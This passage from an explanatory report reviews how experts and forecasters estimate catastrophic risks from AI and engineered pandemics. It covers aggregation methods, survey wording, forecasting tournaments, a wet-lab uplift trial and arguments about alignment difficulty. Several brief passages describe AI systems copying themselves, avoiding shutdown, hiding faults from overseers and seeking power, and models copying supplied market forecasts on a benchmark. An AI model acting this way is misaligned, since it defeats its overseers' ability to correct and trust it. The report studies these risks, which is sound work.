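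This gives odds of about 0.0078, or a probability of 0.8%. So one funder could read that the experts say 6% and another that they say 0.8%, based on the same five answers.

The rules also react differently when one person changes their mind:

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | Highest answer rises from 20% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.2% | 6.2% | 14.2% |
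| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried experts, and barely changes if the least worried expert answers one in a million instead of one in ten thousand. Using the mean makes sense if one of the five experts is right and there is no way to tell which, because the mean is then the overall chance of the event. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. This protects it from a careless answer, but also discards the view of an expert who knows something the others don't.

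The geometric mean of odds treats the answers as noisy measurements whose errors multiply. If new evidence triples everyone's odds, it triples the combined odds too, so the organisers get the same result whether they update the individual answers or the combined one. With the ordinary mean, updating the five answers and then averaging gives 14.2%, while averaging first and then updating gives 16.6%. But if one expert says that the event is impossible, the geometric mean falls to zero, whatever the other four think.

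None of these rules is correct for every purpose. Some studies have found that giving extra weight to outlying opinions works better than simple averaging. Alexey Turchin argues that AI safety planners should plan around the earliest date powerful AI could arrive rather than the median forecast, because they need to be ready in time.

Medians cause a further problem when a question has several steps. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that an engineered virus escapes from a laboratory, and the chance that it then spreads worldwide:

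| | Virus escapes | It spreads, if it escapes | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Cleo | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 5% |

An analyst who multiplied the median answers would report 25%, five times the median of the experts' own totals. The 50% for escape is Ben's answer and the 50% for spread is Ana's, so the calculation combines two answers that no single expert gave together. Beard and colleagues give superintelligent AI as an example. Multiplying the median chance that someone builds it by the median chance that it then causes extinction can give a substantially different figure from the median chance of extinction by that route. Analysts can avoid this by having each expert multiply their own figures first, then combining only the totals.

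### How the question is put

The form of a question influences the answers before anyone combines them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, found this when it surveyed the public alongside its 2022 tournament. Bridget Williams and the institute describe the respondents as college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States. The institute asked 912 of them to give probabilities as percentages, and their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

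The institute then asked people from the same sample to give their answers as "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

The two estimates can't both be what the respondents believed. Most of them probably had no figure in mind and chose one that felt suitably small on the scale they were given. A figure of 1% or 5% feels small on a percentage scale, but 1 in 300,000 may feel quite large to someone who has just read the lightning example. The survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which had more influence. Showing some people the same examples as percentages would help separate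 the two effects. Experts who have thought about extinction for years may be harder to sway, but a survey of the public can't establish that. Even a shift a thousand times smaller would matter, because it would change an estimate by a factor of 750.

Muehlhauser's point that readers interpret words differently holds even when an organisation assigns fixed probability ranges to terms like "likely", as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested such a scheme on 1,202 people. When participants saw numbers, with or without words, their interpretations matched the scheme better than when they saw words alone, and they were better at telling low probabilities from high ones.

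The risk with long questions is instead that people answer a different question from the one the organisers asked. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that this probably happened with one question in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The organisers corrected the wording of their write-up but maintained that their main findings stood.

Some experts won't answer at all. When David Manheim studied the possibility of a natural disease killing a billion people, the infectious-disease specialists he asked had little practice in thinking about probabilities, and they disputed that it could ever happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic and challenged them to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not be. Then he asked what properties such a disease would need to have.

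Once the experts were thinking about a concrete disease, most gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well. One still called the event impossible, but could now say why: public health measures would always be enough to prevent it. That answer is much more useful than an unexplained refusal, because other people can look for cases where such measures failed.

An interviewer who persuades experts not to answer "impossible" may also push their estimates up, and experts who hear the same prompts may agree partly because of those prompts. Outsiders could not judge how much the interviewing affected the answers, because the study was unpublished when Beard and colleagues described it. The specialists also refused to be quoted, because they thought that even discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations.

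### What experts expected from AI and biology

In a more formal study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to a larger group of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked for conditional forecasts, which gave the chance of such an epidemic under thirteen scenarios for what large language models might be able to do.

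The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of them had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. These were their median answers:

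| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers. The test was the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that it has 322 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work and was developed with 57 virologists. Most participants thought no model would match the top team until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched it.

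For one expert with consistent beliefs, the overall risk must be an average of the risk if the model passes and the risk if it does not, weighted by how likely each outcome is. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the model passes can therefore give the model at most a 20% chance of passing (0.3 ÷ 1.5). Once the model passes, that expert should raise their estimate to 1.5%, unless something else has changed.

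A later survey suggests that people may not behave like this. After August 2025, the institute asked another group about human-caused outbreaks in 2028, this time with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. o3 had passed the test months before, yet the group's median was again 0.3%. This shows that one group's conditional forecast can poorly predict what another group will think once the condition is met. It doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the participants were different and some may not have known about o3.

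The experts' figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. A world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza sounds far more dangerous than one in which a model does well on a written test, but the median risk estimate was slightly lower for the first (1.25%) than for the second (1.5%). With 46 respondents the gap may be noise, and it is too small to read much into. The estimates of how much safeguards would reduce the risk are more informative, because a fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is large and the same people gave both answers.

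The overall level is similar to the one in Luca Righetti's bioterrorism model, where the reviewers' medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year with AI help. But Righetti worked on both studies, so the similarity is weak confirmation. The survey does show that a varied group of specialists saw AI as a reason for greater concern about epidemics, and that they badly misjudged how soon a model would pass the test.

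### Testing novices in a laboratory

An experiment can address the separate question of whether a model that passes such a test can help an untrained person do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use.

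The organisers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without their usual safety filters. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Five people in the internet-only group did (6.6%), as did four in the AI group (5.2%). The difference was not statistically significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

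Other results favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did it about six days sooner. AI users also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. From it, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

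*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says the main result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. How much confidence it gives depends on what counts as large. With so few successes in either group, the data are compatible with AI adding up to about 7 percentage points to the completion rate. That counts against the extra 10% of graduates in Righetti's scenario, at least for the models tested and for novices like those in the trial. But Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

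The setting also differed from a real attack in ways that made the work easier in some respects and harder in others. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real novice would have to obtain, and they simplified some of the tasks. But participants could work only during the sessions and had just four hours of training in how to use AI. Two in five AI users never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

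METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a co-author of the trial, adds that companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so results from such trials will usually be about models that newer ones have already replaced. It also tested only novices, so it provides much less evidence on whether AI could help a team of experts design something new.

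Computer-based tasks gave very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of such tasks. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets where experts had been tested. The two studies are compatible if the hard part of the work is handling cells and equipment, or spotting when the model is wrong. In the trial, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and a novice has little basis for noticing such errors.

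The trial also supplied test questions with answers, which expert elicitation on catastrophic risk usually lacks. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). These were the same people who had put the 2028 outbreak risk at 0.3%.

| Median forecast of the share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
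|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, so the gap between the groups could partly be chance.

The researchers then scored everyone on twelve questions that the trial had settled and picked out the best fifth, which is close to what Cooke recommends. These 15 people gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. Selecting for accuracy hardly narrowed the disagreement, as the middle half of their estimates still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than seventy. Skill at predicting how students perform in a laboratory seems to help little in estimating how often someone will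 start an epidemic.

When the forecasters learned the results, 26 of the 65 who replied lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Small changes are reasonable because the trial is evidence about only one of the steps between a capable model and an epidemic. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, they put the risk at 0.7%.

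They did not expect that to happen soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. It is hard to know whether these figures are too high or too low, because forecasters had expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and had then expected it to help beginners in the laboratory far more than it did.

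## Do forecasting tournaments and structured debate settle disagreements?

Averaging people's estimates doesn't show who is right. In a forecasting tournament, participants also debate the questions, earn rewards for accuracy and revise their estimates. If one side has better evidence, the other should move towards it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with catastrophic risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. At the end, the median expert still thought human extinction by 2100 was six times as likely as the median superforecaster did.

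### How the tournament worked

Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results reverses these numbers, but her table includes answers from 88 superforecasters, so Williams must be right. The superforecasters had either earned the label in a 2015 study or done very well in later tournaments run by Good Judgment, a forecasting company. The institute recruited experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk.

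The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers formed mixed teams, in which the two groups tried to persuade each other.
4. Participants read another team's arguments and gave their final forecasts.

Each team wrote a summary of the strongest arguments for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower figures, and the team's main disagreements. The 59 questions ranged from malaria deaths to human extinction. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on them, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

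The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030 and gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. They needed another method for later dates because they could not wait until 2100 to award prizes.

Even the outcome in 2100 may provide little evidence about which group was right, because both thought survival very likely. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by then at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Survival would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03, and after extinction no one could be rewarded for an accurate forecast. Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, who later helped to run this tournament, warned with colleagues in March 2022 that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk.

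Their solution was reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecast on each long-range question and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' answers best got the highest scores. The idea is that someone who understands a question well should be able to predict what other careful people will conclude. Hadshar notes some evidence that people who score well this way are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the same holds for long-range ones.

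Among both superforecasters and experts, people with high reciprocal scores, meaning they were good at predicting others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. This supports the lower estimates if reciprocal scores indicate accuracy. But people often assume that others think as they do, so anyone who shares the majority's view will find it easier to predict, even if the majority is wrong. The superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, not because they were better at predicting the experts. They are a small community who have discussed forecasts together for years.

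### What the two groups expected

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The table lists median probabilities by 2100. The top two rows are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the rest are from Hadshar and Williams. “Experts” means AI experts in the AI rows and biorisk experts in the pathogen rows.

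| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

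The groups were closest on natural pandemics, which have a long record, and much further apart on AI and engineered diseases, which have almost none. But the pathogen figures in the table are weak evidence about the effect of debate, because the institute asked those questions only in surveys before and after the tournament. It feared that discussing them would spread dangerous ideas. Only seven biorisk experts completed the second survey, half as many as the first, so each expert median is one person's answer.

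Participants debated the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. For a natural pathogen, the median estimate of the chance by 2100 was 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among experts. Most teams started from a base rate of 0.3–0.35% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100, then lowered it to account for vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. In effect, the experts divided the starting figure by nearly three and the superforecasters by about six.

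That adjustment may be much too large. In the simulations by Madhav and colleagues, a pandemic that kills at least 100 million people, or about 1.2% of humanity, has a 0.6% chance of occurring each year. That gives a chance of about 37% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, ten times the superforecasters' figure, even though the simulations already include modern medicine. The two groups' forecasts differed by only a factor of two. An onlooker could easily have mistaken this rough agreement for accuracy, and debate is unlikely to expose a mistake that both sides share.

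Some of the experts' answers were also hard to reconcile with each other. They rated a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, yet their median forecast was that no biological weapon would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. The superforecasters expected 0.15 such attacks by states and 0.038 by other groups. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their answers, or may have been thinking of scenarios the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. They could also have expected most of the danger after 2050.

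The participants disagreed less about what to do. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe.

### Was the debate too shallow?

The institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. One possible reason is that they never debated the important points properly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly by asking everyone to work on at least 15 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human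 to superhuman ability.

Other participants described similar problems in comments on the institute's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they no longer remembered the details clearly. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The remaining experts may have been unusually open to strange ideas, or unusually worried.

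The tournament also ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. The institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, but most kept their estimates.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 domain experts who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For eight weeks the participants read background material, held discussions online and by video, and practised summarising each other's arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

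They mainly discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. This small movement was not all due to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave as their reason the attention that politicians and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

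So lack of time and understanding can't be the whole explanation. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he saw no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours. But the researchers had chosen participants because they disagreed strongly, and people with firm views may be the hardest to persuade. The result is weaker evidence of how the same debate would affect undecided people.

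### The search for cruxes

Two people may also disagree about the distant future because they expect different things in the next few years. They would then have a crux, a sub-question whose answer would change their view of the main question, and they could wait for that answer. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030.

A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, the researchers describe one with these values:

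- The event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030.
- If it happens, the person's estimate falls to 6.2%.
- If it does not happen, the estimate rises to 29.7%.

The weighted average of the two later estimates is still 25%, as consistency requires. A crux like this is between 5% and 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the participants in each group had a crux that was at least this informative.

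One of the questions that mattered most to both groups' forecasts was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But they saw only about a 1% chance of that, so they didn't expect to change their minds. The concerned group would become less worried if several more years passed without such a finding. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

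Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one side, so resolving them would often leave the other side's views unchanged. The concerned group would learn most from progress in alignment research, or from a war between major powers, which might speed up investment in AI. The sceptics would learn most from the development of lethal technologies and from AI systems visibly seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

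This fits the 2022 results, in which the forecasters most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators but drew different conclusions about the century.

### What the two sides still disagreed about

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being, so the groups could give similar figures without agreeing about extinction.

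Much of the dispute was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The tournament results also suggest that timing was not the only issue. When the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times without the assumption.

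The groups also had different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants began from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. In the tournament, people who rated AI as more dangerous also tended to give higher estimates of the risk from nuclear weapons and disease, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is in general.

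Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation, that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of embarrassment from being proved wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long range. This evidence is weak, because someone who honestly expects the danger to come from much more capable future systems would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Sceptics who dismiss a distant risk are equally unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

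### Who was right about the first few years?

Some of the 2022 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses 38 of 172 questions, presumably counting each date in a question separately. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of the educated public.

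However, individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These methods did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend method.

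AI was the great surprise. These are the probabilities that each group gave to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
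| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in AI, so it is safer to treat them as one surprise, which favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of two to four. If the results were independent, the factor would be about 65.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

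### Does short-term accuracy show whom to trust about 2100?

The organisers had hoped that people who forecast the first few years well would agree about the long term. They divided participants into four groups by short-term accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A funder therefore can't use the superforecasters' track record to justify choosing 0.38% over 3% as the probability of extinction from AI. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't justify choosing 3% either, since progress on tests is only one part of the argument. One estimate could still be nearly right and the other badly wrong, but a funder couldn't tell which from these data.

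A link may also exist but have been too weak to detect. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe growing evidence that skill at short-term forecasting is a stable trait, so people with an accurate record tend to remain accurate. But the tournament had only 38 resolved questions, several of them closely related. Most participants were also fairly good forecasters to begin with, and the effect of skill is harder to detect among people who differ little in it.

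Older forecasts do little to settle the matter. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead and found that many were too vague to check and few came with probabilities. Most also lacked a simple baseline for comparison, so he could not tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult to make. The 2022 tournament avoids these faults, but its record is still short.

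The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of nine, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09. Even after 2030, researchers will have to judge how far accuracy on eight-year forecasts carries over to 78-year forecasts.

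### Estimates in 2026

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The organisers asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

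| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Participants argued that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. But speed may not explain all of the fivefold difference by 2100, since a world with rapid progress could differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation. Anyone who wants a single figure also has to judge how likely each scenario is.

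The 2026 experts gave 10% assuming rapid progress, slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without assuming any particular speed, even though AI had advanced faster than expected since 2022. The two groups consisted of different people, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. But it is a reason not to treat either figure as the view of AI experts in general.

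The superforecasters were more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the public 35%. So the low estimates of extinction risk that the superforecasters gave in 2022 don't mean they thought AI was harmless.

The same survey shows how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

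### Could AI systems make better forecasts?

AI systems can answer far more questions than any panel of experts, so researchers can test their accuracy much faster. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tests AI systems on automatically generated questions about events that have not happened yet, so the systems can't have learned the answers from their training data.

When people say that AI forecasting systems have reached "superforecaster level", they usually mean that the systems match the combined forecasts of a group of skilled people, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). For ForecastBench, researchers gave each person 20 questions from a set of 200 and combined the answers. The forecasting site Metaculus has compared a combination of the best AI systems with about ten expert forecasters on around 100 questions.

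An AI model's high score on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, can overstate its own forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the test's managers, who found that several models copied the prediction-market forecasts they received with the questions. GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a percentage point of it. Good Judgment also objects that the human superforecasters in the test did not work in teams, where they do best. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the finding about copying comes from the test's managers.

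Copying a good market is a sensible way to predict an election, but it doesn't help with extinction by 2100, because a trader who correctly bet on extinction could not collect the winnings. Even an AI system that beat every superforecaster on short-term questions would not solve the problem from the 2022 tournament, since nobody has shown that accuracy on such questions carries over to questions about the end of the century. The system's estimate of extinction risk might not be independent evidence either, because its training text could well include the tournament's published medians.

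## How do researchers judge how hard AI alignment will be?

No developer has yet had to align an AI system far more capable than people, so researchers have no past attempts to count. Forecasting tournaments have not settled how dangerous such systems would be. Researchers therefore base their arguments on how developers train AI and how current systems behave. Some of their disagreement comes from using "hard" to mean different things.

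### What "hard" could mean

One meaning is the amount of work alignment would take. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a scale from very easy to impossible in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) and divided it into three scenarios:

| Scenario | What alignment would take | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Little more than the methods of 2023 | Speed up beneficial uses and perhaps turn to wider social risks |
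| Intermediate | A substantial scientific and engineering effort | Find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them |
| Pessimistic | No method would work | Gather evidence of this and press institutions to prevent the development of dangerous systems |

In 2023, alignment methods included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the kind they prefer. Anthropic did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. It has a commercial interest in the answer, because in the pessimistic scenario nobody, including Anthropic, should build very advanced AI.

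"Hard" can also mean likely to go wrong. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a safe method may cost money or make a system less capable, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage. Alignment could then fail even if researchers know how to do it.

Calling alignment hard can also mean that people would struggle to notice and correct failures. Anthropic compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. Carlsmith adds that nuclear contamination, however hard to clean up, isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI system that wanted power would work against the people trying to stop it. If one system in ten turns out badly, engineers may cope if they can find and repair it, but perhaps not if it can hide its faults until it is too powerful to stop.

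### When experts have nothing to say

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Holden Karnofsky recalls that when he first heard about the alignment problem in 2007, he followed the basic logic but felt unqualified to judge it. The main group working on the problem, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had hardly any endorsements from people with relevant expertise, which he took as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments.

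By 2012 he thought he had found one. Developers might build AI as a tool for people to use rather than as an agent that pursues its own goals, and friends in technical fields found this idea intuitive. But after moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the alignment problem and had no concrete reasons for dismissing it.

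Then Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made much the same case as the institute had. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it won a lot of praise, and at least one prominent AI researcher, Stuart Russell, agreed that there was a problem. None of the researchers' criticisms that Karnofsky saw used the argument about tools. He concluded that no field had the relevant expertise.

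Karnofsky's reasoning about the silence is sound, because experts who have never considered an argument won't endorse it whether it is right or wrong. Their silence is therefore little evidence against the argument, but that is no reason to believe it. Karnofsky also says that as he came to think better of the effective altruism community, he became more inclined to trust arguments associated with it. Carlsmith similarly warns that the people he talks to most about AI risk, his friends and colleagues, are "heavily selected" for being worried about it.

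### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote out the case for concern as six premises so that people could dispute them one at a time. It covers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. He calls them "APS" systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

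Each probability below assumes the earlier premises are true. The right-hand column shows the median answers a group of superforecasters gave Good Judgment in May 2023, which Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
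| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
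| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The third premise is about the difficulty of alignment, and it makes a comparison. "Aligned" here means the system would not seek power in unintended ways in any situation it would actually meet in use. This is less demanding than perfect alignment, because developers can also limit what a system can do and where they use it.

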